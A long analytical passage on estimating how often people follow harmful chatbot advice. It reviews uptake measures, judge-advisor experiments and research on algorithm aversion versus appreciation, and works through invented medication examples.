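For a yes-or-no decision, the natural measure is the share of people who switch to the adviser's answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), an experiment on advice from machine learning models, showed participants the advice only when it differed from their first choice. In a pilot with ten students, nobody had changed their answer after seeing advice that matched it.

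The switching rate applies only to people who initially disagreed with the advice, so multiplying it by the number of all harmful answers gives the wrong total. Suppose 1,000 pregnant women ask a chatbot about ibuprofen. It correctly tells 900 to avoid the drug and wrongly tells 100 that it is safe.

| Answer received | Women who had planned to take ibuprofen | Women who had planned to avoid it |
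|---|---|---|
| Right: avoid it | 270, of whom 216 drop the plan | 630, who all still avoid it |
| Wrong: it is safe | 30, who all still take it | 70, of whom 14 switch to taking it |

After the wrong answer, 44 of the 100 women take ibuprofen, so wrong-advice uptake is 44%. Subtracting the baseline of 30 who would have taken it anyway leaves 14 extra women exposed to the drug. The switching rate is 20%, because 14 of the 70 women who would not otherwise have taken ibuprofen now do. Applying that rate to those 70 gives the same 14 extra women, but applying it to all 100 would incorrectly give 20. Subtracting the baseline from the 14 who switched would also be an error, because it would subtract the baseline twice.

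The overall rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show any of this. In the example, 890 of the 1,000 women (89%) end up doing what the chatbot said, but 660 would have done so by coincidence if they had all ignored its answer. The overall switching rate of 23% is no better a guide to harm, because 216 of the 230 switches are improvements.

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that separate these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who correct themselves among those who start out wrong and receive right advice, here 216 ÷ 270, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their original plan among those who start out right and receive wrong advice, here 56 ÷ 70, also 80%. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 100% gives the rate at which wrong advice leads people to abandon sound plans. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, ten used the first measure, nine used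 the second, and eight reported overall agreement.

Both measures leave out the 30 women who had already planned to take the drug when the chatbot told them it was safe. Without that reassurance, some might have asked a pharmacist, as Joan did. An experiment that shows advice only when it disagrees with the user can't detect this kind of harm. Finding it requires a comparison group that receives no advice.

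Weight of advice should also be measured separately for right and wrong advice. In Love and colleagues' experiment, the mean weight was 0.57 while the machine was accurate and 0.32 after its recommendations got worse. It was still 0.50 on the first of the worse recommendations. Participants saw the true answer after every round, so they could learn to doubt the machine. Many chatbot users never find out that an answer was wrong, so 0.50 is more relevant to them than 0.32.

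### Stated intention and the gap before action

Asking people what they would do is cheap and safe, since nobody has to act on the harmful advice. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of imaginary decisions in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In one, they chose between keeping a hotel booking for a meeting and moving the meeting to a better room that was free. Without AI, people told they had already paid a $300 fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than people told they had paid $30. The gap was 16 points among people who first had to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model Google has since replaced.

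BIT treats such answers as a likely upper limit on real behaviour. Uneven dropout may also have inflated them. About 94% of the group without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of the group that had to consult it. If people who dislike AI were more likely to drop out, those who remained were unusually willing to follow it.

Research on health behaviour gives an idea of how much intentions can overstate action. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening in which a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not. Only 7% of people who didn't intend to act did so anyway. For physical activity, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, report a similar gap of 46%, calculated as:

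intention-behaviour gap = people who intended to act but did not ÷ all people who intended to act

Experiments also show that intentions change more than behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 tests in which researchers tried to change people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. According to McDermott (2016), intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. A later analysis of physical activity found changes of 0.45 in intentions and 0.15 in behaviour.

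Suppose 40% of the people who receive a harmful answer say they will follow it. If 53% of them follow it, along with 7% of the rest, the actual uptake is (0.40 × 0.53) + (0.60 × 0.07) = 25%.

Those rates should not be used as a standard correction for AI advice, because the studies mostly concern healthy habits that take effort. Sheeran and Webb (2016) note in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that people are more likely to carry out intentions when the action is easy. Taking a tablet from the cupboard is much easier than exercising three times a week, and staying at home instead of going to hospital takes no effort. People who intend to follow harmful advice that is this easy to follow probably do so more than half the time.

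Stated intention can also underestimate uptake. Sheeran and Webb cite studies in which bad moods and high arousal led people to take risks they had not intended to take. Someone who calmly tells a researcher that she would never stop her medication may stop taking it when she is upset.

The wording of the question also matters. Jekauc and colleagues recommend that the intention and the behaviour match in target, action, context and time. "Will you take ibuprofen tonight?" is therefore better than "Would you follow this advice?" Even a well-worded question measures only intention. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised a study of nearly 8,000 people because its title and abstract were about motivating action when it had measured only intentions.

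### Self-reports and records

Researchers can instead ask people weeks later what they did, as in a British trial of chatbot advice. Self-reports cover real decisions, including private ones that leave no record. However, people forget, and they may want to appear sensible.

Studies of NHS 111, England's telephone line for medical problems that are not emergencies, suggest that the error in self-reports can be large. In a postal survey, more than 80% of callers said they had followed the advice. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, which used records of what callers did next, found that 49% had. The two studies covered different callers and may have defined compliance differently, so misreporting may not explain the whole gap. But the same paper describes a review of telephone advice services in which studies based on self-reports also tended to find higher compliance than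 those based on records.

Self-reports could overstate or understate how often people follow harmful advice. A caller may claim to have followed a nurse's advice in order to seem obedient, while a chatbot user who followed a foolish suggestion may be embarrassed to admit it. Injured people may also be more likely to answer a survey, or less able to.

Records of what people did are usually the strongest evidence. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls in one English region to visits to emergency departments. It found that 11% of the patients told to look after themselves or see a family doctor went to an emergency department anyway. A questionnaire could not easily cover so many people, and it would rely on their memory.

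Records can still miss people who acted, because a hospital database doesn't show that a caller visited a pharmacist or took a relative's tablets. Records can also count people as following advice that had no effect on them. In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, 81% of callers complied when the advice was to seek no further care, compared with 42% when it was to go to an emergency department and 35% when it was to see a family doctor or similar service. Some of the 81% would have stayed at home even if they hadn't called, and they belong in the baseline, as do people who would have waited at home even without a chatbot's false reassurance.

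### Matching the measure to the decision

In every row of the table, the measure should cover only cases in which the advice was wrong or harmful.

| Type of decision | Example | Measure to use | Main error to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amount, where each extra unit does equal harm | Overpaying for a service | Mean weight of advice | Too low for users who had no estimate of their own |
| An amount with a danger point | Savings in a risky asset, or a drug dose | Share of people whose final amount passes the danger point | The mean weight can be far too high or too low as a guide |
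| A yes-or-no choice made at once | Taking ibuprofen in pregnancy | Share who switch from a safe choice to the harmful one | Misses people whom the advice reassured in a bad plan |
| A course of action that takes weeks of effort | A harmful diet | Records if they exist, otherwise self-reports at follow-up | Stated intention is usually too high |
| Doing nothing | Staying at home with a serious infection | Observed action, compared with people who received no advice | Counts people who would have done nothing anyway |
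| An action that leaves a reliable record | Buying shares or visiting a hospital | Observed action | Misses actions outside the records |
| An action too dangerous to allow in a study | Stopping insulin | Stated intention, with full uptake as a cautious check | Too high for difficult actions, and possibly too low for impulsive ones |

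## Starting values from experiments with human advisers

An analyst without data on a product's users can take a starting value from judge-advisor experiments. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. The figure depended on what the experimenters had told participants about the adviser.

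| Description of the adviser | Mean weight of advice | Allowing for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as a novice | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral, such as another participant | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| High quality, such as an expert or the average of many people | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The last column adjusts for experiments with low weights that seem to be missing from the published record. A statistical test found signs of this gap in the whole collection, but not in any of the three groups separately. The paper describes 0.32 and 0.37 as statistically different in one place and as no different in another, so an analyst shouldn't rely on the difference between them.

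Age, gender and culture had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence about children and older people, because only two studies included anyone under 18 and only one focused on people over 65. The comparison also used each sample's average age and share of women, which could hide differences between individuals.

The weights varied a great deal between experiments, from 0.11 for German students guessing calories to 0.75 for German children of four or five deciding how much to feed some animals. Chance differences between samples account for almost none of this spread. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply that about 95% of results should fall between 0.07 and 0.71, and an analyst who uses the average should use that range too.

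### What the average leaves out

Most participants were students or online workers who guessed things like a stranger's weight, the distance between two cities or the date of a historical event. In 111 of the 129 samples, they dealt with the adviser through a computer, much as a chatbot user does. But the meta-analysis excluded choices between options, such as whether to go to hospital, so it gives no starting value for the switching rate in yes-or-no decisions.

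It also gives no separate weight for wrong advice. Bailey and colleagues conclude that people respond to how good an adviser seems and not to how accurate the advice is. However, they could code accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of their main analysis, so the data can't establish that people don't respond to accuracy.

An earlier experiment is more useful for estimating harm because it measured how much weight people give to misleading advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 76 people to date historical events, then showed them advice that a computer had generated by adding years to their guesses or subtracting years from them. Half of the advice pointed away from the true date. Averaged across the conditions, participants gave this misleading advice a weight of about 0.28, compared with 0.34 for advice that pointed toward the truth. They had some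 ability to recognise bad advice, but they reduced its weight by less than a fifth. A similar reduction is a reasonable first guess for chatbot users who can't check an answer.

### Why people discount advice

In most of these experiments, the adviser knows about as much as the participant, so weighting both opinions equally would usually give the most accurate answer. People tend to favour their own opinion instead, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

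*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) studied how people weigh advice, using questions about historical dates. Participants learned the correct answer after revising each estimate, so they could track how good the advice was. They gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both, and the average weight in the first experiment was 0.29.

Yaniv later repeated the procedure without revealing the correct answers. Thirty students answered 15 questions, and each piece of advice was a random estimate from an earlier group of students. Participants earned about 30 cents for every final answer that was more accurate than average. Although the advice was slightly more accurate than their own guesses, they gave it an average weight of only 0.27. But in 22% of cases, they moved at least 65% of the way to the advice, which would have taken them past the danger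 point in the earlier example of the savers.

In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer gave people a low, medium or high level of training in making predictions from a set of cues. They then tested them without feedback and offered them advice from people whose experience also varied. Participants typically moved 20 to 30% of the way toward the advice. They took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, but even experienced participants took some from novices. Harvey and Fischer suggest that people take advice partly to improve their judgment, partly because they are reluctant to reject help altogether, and partly to share responsibility for the outcome.

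Researchers disagree about why people discount advice. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's number. This fits his finding that the better-informed half of the students, who presumably had more reasons for their estimates, gave advice less weight (0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest).

Yaniv and Kleinberger also emphasise reputation, arguing that people worry more about bad advice from an average adviser than they hope for good advice, so an average adviser has trouble earning a better reputation than a poor adviser. The small gap between low-quality and neutral advisers in the meta-analysis is consistent with this. But a reputation built through experience can't explain why Yaniv's students discounted advice, because a different adviser answered each question and the students never learned who was right.

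A third possibility is that people want to keep their own view, either to be consistent or because they think they know better. Yaniv objects that his participants typed their answers in private, with nobody to impress, and earned money for accuracy. A simple preference for one's own view also doesn't explain why people give better advice more weight. These are good arguments about history quizzes, but someone who asks a chatbot about a diet she has already recommended to her friends has more pride at stake.

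The reason people discount advice affects what will change their uptake of an AI product's advice. If they discount it because they can't see the adviser's reasons, they should give more weight to a chatbot that explains its answers at length than to a bare number, whether or not the explanation is correct. If discounting comes from reputation, users should follow more of the product's advice as they have good experiences with it, including the occasional wrong answer. If people are protecting their own view, they should resist advice most when it contradicts a plan they already have.

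### Distance between the advice and the first opinion

Yaniv found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. In the experiment with computer-generated advice, better-informed participants gave an average weight of 0.31 to advice that was 15 to 20 years from their own estimate, and 0.23 to advice that was 70 to 75 years from it.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argued that sorting advice into near, intermediate and far was too coarse to show the real pattern. In six experiments with a much finer range of distances, they found that people gave the least weight to advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. Close advice got little weight because many people saw no reason to change their answer.

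However, people still moved further when the advice was further from their initial answer. Suppose Lena plans to take 400 mg of a painkiller. If a chatbot recommends 500 mg and she gives this a weight of 0.4, she takes 440 mg. If it recommends 1,200 mg, she takes 600 mg even if she gives this a weight of only 0.25. An analyst should therefore multiply the weight by the distance before concluding that a low weight protects users from extreme advice.

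People's tendency to discount advice far from their own estimates may also do little to protect the less-informed, who need that protection most. In another of Yaniv's experiments, which used other people's real estimates as advice, less-informed participants gave distant advice a weight of 0.49, compared with 0.17 among the better-informed.

Advice that matches a person's first opinion can affect them even when its weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues found that the closer the advice was to people's first opinion, the more confident they became in their final answer. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments in which such agreement could make people more overconfident. The same could happen to the women in the earlier example whose plan to take ibuprofen matched the chatbot's wrong advice.

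### Difficult questions

People probably rely on advice more when a question is hard, although the best-known evidence is now in doubt. In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), Gino and Moore reported two experiments in which people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. In November 2024, Moore wrote on the paper's Many Co-Authors page that a replication had not confirmed the results. He believed that Gino had collected, entered and analysed the data, and had never had access to the raw files himself. He was unsure whether the paper's claims were true.

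That paper is not a sound basis for a numerical adjustment, but the general idea has other support. For example, Yaniv's less-informed participants gave more weight to advice. Bailey and colleagues also found that, with neutral advisers, people moved 55% of the way to the advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts and ratings of services, and 35% on questions with a definite answer. Many people ask chatbots about uncertain matters, such as whether to sell some shares or leave a partner. For those, 0.55 is a better starting value than 0.37, but it still applies only to answers on a numerical scale.

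The meta-analysis includes 16 datasets from papers with Gino as first author. Their weights average about 0.45, so removing them would lower the overall figure of 0.39 by only about 0.01. The evidence on whether people asked for the advice depends far more on these datasets.

### Advice that people seek or pay for

Only five of the 129 datasets let participants decide whether to receive advice, and four of those five come from Gino's papers. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between optional and imposed advice, but with so few datasets they could easily have missed a real difference.

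*Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) compared free and paid advice on American history questions. Participants could pay $4 for another student's answers to a set of 15 questions.

| | Free advice | Paid advice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose whether to receive it | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Participants received it automatically | 0.42 | 0.62 |

These differences need independent confirmation before anyone uses them in an estimate. Gino describes two earlier experiments by other researchers in which people who paid in advance for expert advice used it more, but they may have valued the advice because it came from experts, regardless of the payment. A chatbot's paying subscribers may follow its advice more often than its free users do, and a developer could check this in its own data.

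Even if Gino's figures are right, the small difference between 0.46 and 0.42 is weak evidence about people who seek advice from a chatbot. When the advice was free, 95% of participants accepted it, so accepting it hardly distinguished those who wanted help from those who didn't. Someone who describes her symptoms to a chatbot has shown a much stronger wish for an answer.

### Users who have no opinion of their own

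The biggest difference between these experiments and a chatbot conversation is that every participant starts with an estimate, while a chatbot user may not have one. All three explanations of discounting depend on that estimate. A user with no opinion has no private reasons to favour, no view to protect and nothing to compare with the advice of someone they doubt.

The first of three experiments in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) compared two groups of students estimating the calories in foods. One group saw the food's name, made an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and answered again. The other group saw a letter in place of the name, so they had only six other people's estimates to go on. Students who knew the food kept their own first estimate 52.5% of the time. Those who didn't know it chose the first estimate in their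 list only 12.3% of the time, and weighted the six opinions much more equally.

In the third experiment, students first answered from the advice alone, and then the researchers told them the food's name. Most changed their answer, but they still ended up closer to the average advice than students who had known the name from the start. This suggests that someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about a question may stay closer to its answer, even if she thinks about it afterwards.

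The students without an opinion were also more accurate, because the errors of six independent people partly cancelled out. A chatbot user who relies on one answer does not get this benefit.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary user depends on advice. Unlike a patient, who knows her own symptoms, the students didn't know what food they were judging. They also had to give an answer, while a chatbot user can drop the matter or ask somebody else. But the experiment still shows clearly enough that people with no figure in mind rely on advice more, so an analyst shouldn't apply a weight of 0.37 or 0.48 to them.

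An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 100 people ask about a painkiller with a normal dose of 400 mg, and a chatbot wrongly recommends 800 mg. Sixty of them usually take 400 mg and give the advice an average weight of 0.4, so they take an extra 160 mg each on average. The other forty have never used the drug. Of these, 36 take the full 800 mg and four follow the packet. The average excess is:

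[(60 × 160) + (36 × 400)] ÷ 100 = 240 mg

Applying the weight of 0.4 to everyone would give 160 mg, which is a third too low. The weight of 0.48 for high-quality advisers would give 192 mg, which is still too low. In this example, the analyst would learn more by finding out how many users have a usual dose than by refining the weight.

### Real decisions and higher stakes

Changing a number on a screen takes no effort, but following a chatbot's advice may mean cooking different meals for months or arguing with a landlord. For actions that take this much effort, the experimental weights are probably too high, for the same reasons that people often do less than they intend.

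Higher stakes could raise or lower uptake. A person facing surgery has good reason to get a second opinion, which would lower the uptake of wrong advice. But she may also want somebody to share responsibility for the decision, one of Harvey and Fischer's reasons for taking advice, and that would raise uptake. Bailey and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy had no independent effect on the weight people gave advice, but the rewards were only a few dollars, so this is weak evidence about decisions that could seriously harm someone's health.

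Yaniv cites evidence from outside the laboratory, a 1989 review by Kessler which concluded that genetic counselling did not dramatically change people's decisions about having children. Their intentions beforehand were the best predictor of what they decided. These people had expert advice on a serious matter, but many had presumably thought about it for a long time. A chatbot user with an equally settled plan may be just as hard to persuade, so an analyst should also run the estimate for such users with a weight well below 0.37.

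## Whether a machine adviser is followed more or less than a person

The weights in the previous section describe how people treat advice from other people. Before applying them to a chatbot, an analyst needs to know whether users treat a machine's advice differently. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to give opposite answers. One found algorithm aversion, where people use advice less because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The other found algorithm appreciation, where people use the same advice more because it supposedly comes from an algorithm.

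### Aversion after seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on forecasts. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, from information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions for the same students. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast that came close.

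Before choosing, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result each time. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

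Mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.0 among people with no experience of it and 2.5 among those who had seen it perform. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly change people's confidence in themselves. Many had also expected far too much of the model. In one of the airline studies, people without experience of it thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked 6 perfectly.

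Seeing the model perform did not always make people much less likely to choose it. Among people in that study who still thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. These figures also don't measure uptake, because a participant who bet on herself used none of the model's forecasts, while a chatbot user can take part of an answer from a tool she has doubts about.

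### Appreciation for identical advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used judge-advisor experiments in *Algorithm appreciation*. In each experiment, all participants received the same numerical advice, but some read that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm.

| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight when advice came from people | Weight when advice came from an algorithm |
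|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attracted one person would be to another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The advice was always an average of many earlier estimates, so it could truthfully be described as coming from an algorithm or from other people. In the attraction experiment, participants read about a man called Mike or a woman called Julia, looked at a photograph of another person, and predicted how attractive and funny Mike or Julia would find that person and how much they would enjoy a dinner date. Even in this experiment, participants moved their predictions further toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to 48 other people.

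A later experiment repeated the photograph task with university students and described the human adviser as one other participant. Students gave advice a weight of 0.35 when it came from the person and 0.50 when it came from the algorithm. In a third group, 52 students could choose which adviser to hear from, and 39 chose the algorithm.

In these experiments, relying more on the algorithm usually made people more accurate, because its advice was good. In the photograph task, the algorithm estimated the person's weight at 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how far people follow wrong advice. Participants also received no feedback, so they had no reason to lose trust in the adviser.

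### Researchers predicted the wrong sign

Logg and colleagues also tested whether specialists could have predicted the attraction result. They recruited 119 academic researchers, about a third of them graduate students, through personal requests and the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. The researchers saw the experiment's materials, including both descriptions of the adviser, and read how to calculate weight of advice and how people usually respond to advice in such experiments. They then predicted the average weight participants had given each adviser on each of the three questions, knowing that accurate predictions would improve their chances of winning $100.

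On average, researchers predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people actually gave it about 0.12 less. Senior researchers' predictions were no more accurate than graduate students'.

An error like this could badly distort an estimate of harm. If an evaluator knew that people gave human advice a weight of 0.26 and accepted the researchers' view of algorithms, she would predict a weight of 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12 for an algorithm's advice, less than a third of the true 0.38. If harm grows in proportion to how far people move, she would underestimate the harm by the same proportion.

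Evaluators who guess uptake usually know less than these researchers did. They may not have seen typical values from earlier experiments, and nobody pays them for being right. Agreement within a team is weak evidence, because people who have read the same papers can all be wrong in the same direction. The researchers may have been especially prone to this, since algorithm aversion was a popular idea in their field and many people would expect a machine to be bad at matchmaking. Their error shows that a confident guess can get the direction of the effect wrong, so a team without data should run its estimate twice, assuming first that users follow a machine more than a person and then that they follow it less. The result comes from a single task, so it can't show that specialists are always wrong about uptake.

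### Whether seeing mistakes explains the difference

Logg and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. Their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who hadn't seen forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent, and only those who had seen the model's forecasts turned against it. On this account, chatbot users who never discover that an answer was wrong should behave like Logg's participants.

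People who see an algorithm's mistakes don't always give its advice less weight. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had people in Britain forecast the height of a river over ten rounds and decide how high to stack sandbags. The advice in the first round was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. The advice in the other nine rounds was good. Some participants thought the advice came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. On average, participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.40 and the expert's a weight of 0.31. Leffrang and colleagues found no aversion to the algorithm immediately after the bad advice, and participants' use of its advice then grew faster than their use of the expert's. With only 87 people in the final analysis, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

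Schultze and Darrah, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* (2025), tried to create the best possible conditions for algorithm aversion. They suspected that most judge-advisor experiments had missed it because participants could not learn that the algorithm was good but imperfect. In their preregistered study, they gave participants that information and still found algorithm appreciation. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems* (2026), report the same result from two preregistered studies, one of which may be the earlier study. Participants again gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Adding a human to the process did not further increase the weight they gave the advice.

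These results are strong evidence that one visible mistake does not make people ignore a machine, but they are less informative about a machine that is often wrong. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days outside the laboratory, and they tended to use inaccurate advice less if it came from an algorithm. This result is the most relevant to harm because it concerns bad advice. It suggests that label effects found with good advice could shrink or reverse when the advice is wrong, at least for people who have time to learn how reliable the adviser is.

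### Choosing an adviser and using its advice

Some of the disagreement probably comes from asking people to choose between sources. In many studies of aversion, one source is the participant's own judgment, and people who reject the algorithm may think highly of their own judgment. Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task, using 403 people who had seen no forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have the algorithm's estimate determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

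People's high regard for their own judgment therefore weakens their preference for algorithmic advice, but it can't fully explain why they reject that advice. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model make mistakes also abandoned it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own.

Harvey and De Baets suggest in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) that the form of the decision could matter too. Some experiments ask people which forecaster they prefer, while others give them a forecast and measure how far they move their own estimates toward it. A person can prefer her own judgment overall and still move her estimate 40% of the way toward an algorithm's.

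Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences had no effect on how persuasive the advice was. Its persuasiveness depended on how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

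These participants received advice without asking for it, while chatbot users choose their adviser, so the two groups may not respond to advice in the same way. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants had to request advice from a source they had chosen. They tended to choose a combination of human and algorithm when they could, but revised their forecasts by similar amounts whichever source they chose.

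This suggests that dislike of AI mainly affects the first factor in the harm formula, the number of conversations. Suppose Nadia distrusts chatbots and never uses one, while Sami uses one every day. The developer's usage figures already exclude Nadia. An analyst who also lowers the uptake figure because "people distrust AI" counts her distrust twice and applies it to users like Sami.

### Subjective tasks and imagined decisions

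People may accept a machine's help with arithmetic but want a person's help with matters of taste or feeling. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Their own experiments on songs and attraction seem to contradict this, but participants in those experiments predicted what other people would like. The attraction experiment is therefore weak evidence about someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, because she wants advice about her own life.

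Logg and Schlund proposed another explanation in 2024, that people prefer a person's advice when they imagine a decision and a machine's advice when they make a real one. This fits a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, in which participants imagined being patients and followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. However, participants may have thought the doctor was better qualified, so perceived expertise could explain the result as much as the imaginary setting does.

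People asked to imagine a decision don't always prefer a human adviser to an algorithm. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, argue that some earlier studies favoured the human by giving people poor or unequal information about the two advisers. In the first of their three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing part of their income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. The researchers varied how much profit each offered and whether the participant kept the final say. The average preference was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), which did not differ significantly from the midpoint of 4.

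In the experiments, both profit and control influenced people's choices, so studies of automated decisions may not apply when a chatbot's user makes the decision.

### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses that combine many kinds of response tend to find that people are less favourable to AI than to humans. These analyses measure the gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A negative d here means that people preferred humans.

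Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21, where a negative value means aversion to AI. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found a small reluctance to accept AI that has been decreasing. Their review counts both attitudes and behaviour as acceptance.

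*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, reviewed 442 results from 163 studies of 82,078 people. It tested the prediction that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task needs a personal approach. When both conditions held, the effect size (d) was 0.27 in favour of AI. Otherwise it was −0.50, in favour of humans.

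The pattern is plausible but hard to apply to a chatbot. According to MIT Sloan, a group of raters assessed how capable AI seemed and how much personalisation each task needed, so the categories depend on their judgment and may not match what a product's users think. A general chatbot also handles tasks from several categories, since the same user might ask it to check a tax calculation and then ask how to tell her children about a divorce.

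Results within each category also vary widely. For the category most favourable to AI, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80% of new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, with eight outliers removed, so a new study could still find aversion. The included articles end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many concern topics such as job interviews, restaurant robots and self-driving cars. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded more negatively to robots than to other AI, while the *Psychological Bulletin* review found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body.

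That review also found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. A survey in which users say they prefer the AI could therefore lead to an overestimate of how often they follow it.

The strongest evidence for a downward adjustment comes from a meta-analysis of generative AI advice in marketing research, which the American Marketing Association describes in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. People who had to decide whether to follow the advice generally preferred human advice, while bystanders who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. The decision-makers' preference was weaker when the decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

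This finding matters for a harm estimate because it concerns people making decisions, not just giving opinions in a poll. It seems to conflict with the judge-advisor experiments, whose participants had to decide how far to follow the advice. Psychological distance might explain the difference, since a decision about surgery affects a person's own life far more than guessing a stranger's weight or a song's chart position. If so, people might follow a machine more than a person on trivial questions and less on the questions where bad advice does most harm. Researchers could test this by giving people identical advice about serious personal decisions and varying only its source.

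### How much to adjust

The best central estimate of the weight of advice for a general chatbot is the same as for human advisers, with a range from about 0.10 lower to 0.15 higher.

The top of the range comes from Logg and colleagues' first three experiments, where the algorithm's advantage was between 0.12 and 0.16. The bottom is a rough conversion of the average effect that Zehnle and colleagues found, d = −0.21. Multiplying this by about 0.36, the standard deviation of the weights in Logg's photograph experiment, gives −0.08, or −0.10 with a small margin. The conversion treats attitudes as if they were weights of advice, so it is good enough only for setting a range. The same method converts the −0.50 from the *Psychological Bulletin* review to −0.18, which an analyst could use as an extra check for a product that gives advice about intimate or emotional matters.

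The judge-advisor experiments consistently favour the algorithm, but we chose zero because their human advisers received unusually low weights. Across the first three experiments, the average weight was 0.26 for people and 0.40 for algorithms. The algorithms' average is almost the same as the overall average of 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis from the previous section. Adding Logg's difference of 0.14 to 0.39 would give 0.53, which is higher than the algorithm's average weight in any of the experiments above.

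The range makes only a modest difference in the previous section's painkiller example, where the average excess dose was 240 mg. If the adjustment affects only the 60 users who have a usual dose, changing their weight from 0.4 to 0.30 lowers the average excess to 216 mg, and changing it to 0.55 raises the average to 276 mg.

An uptake figure from people using a chatbot needs no adjustment, because it already includes any effect of the adviser being a machine. A comparison between two chatbots needs none either, unless one of them is presented as human. For yes-or-no decisions, a difference in weight of advice can't be added to a percentage of people who switch, so the analyst should look for direct measurements.

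The comparison with a person matters most when a chatbot replaces one. A telephone nurse also gives some bad advice, and the baseline should include the harm from it. If callers follow the chatbot more readily than they followed the nurse, it has to be more accurate to avoid causing more harm. Leffrang and colleagues found weights of 0.40 for an algorithm and 0.31 for a human expert. If harm is proportional to weight, the chatbot would have to give equally harmful advice nearly a quarter less often than the nurse to cause the same amount of harm.

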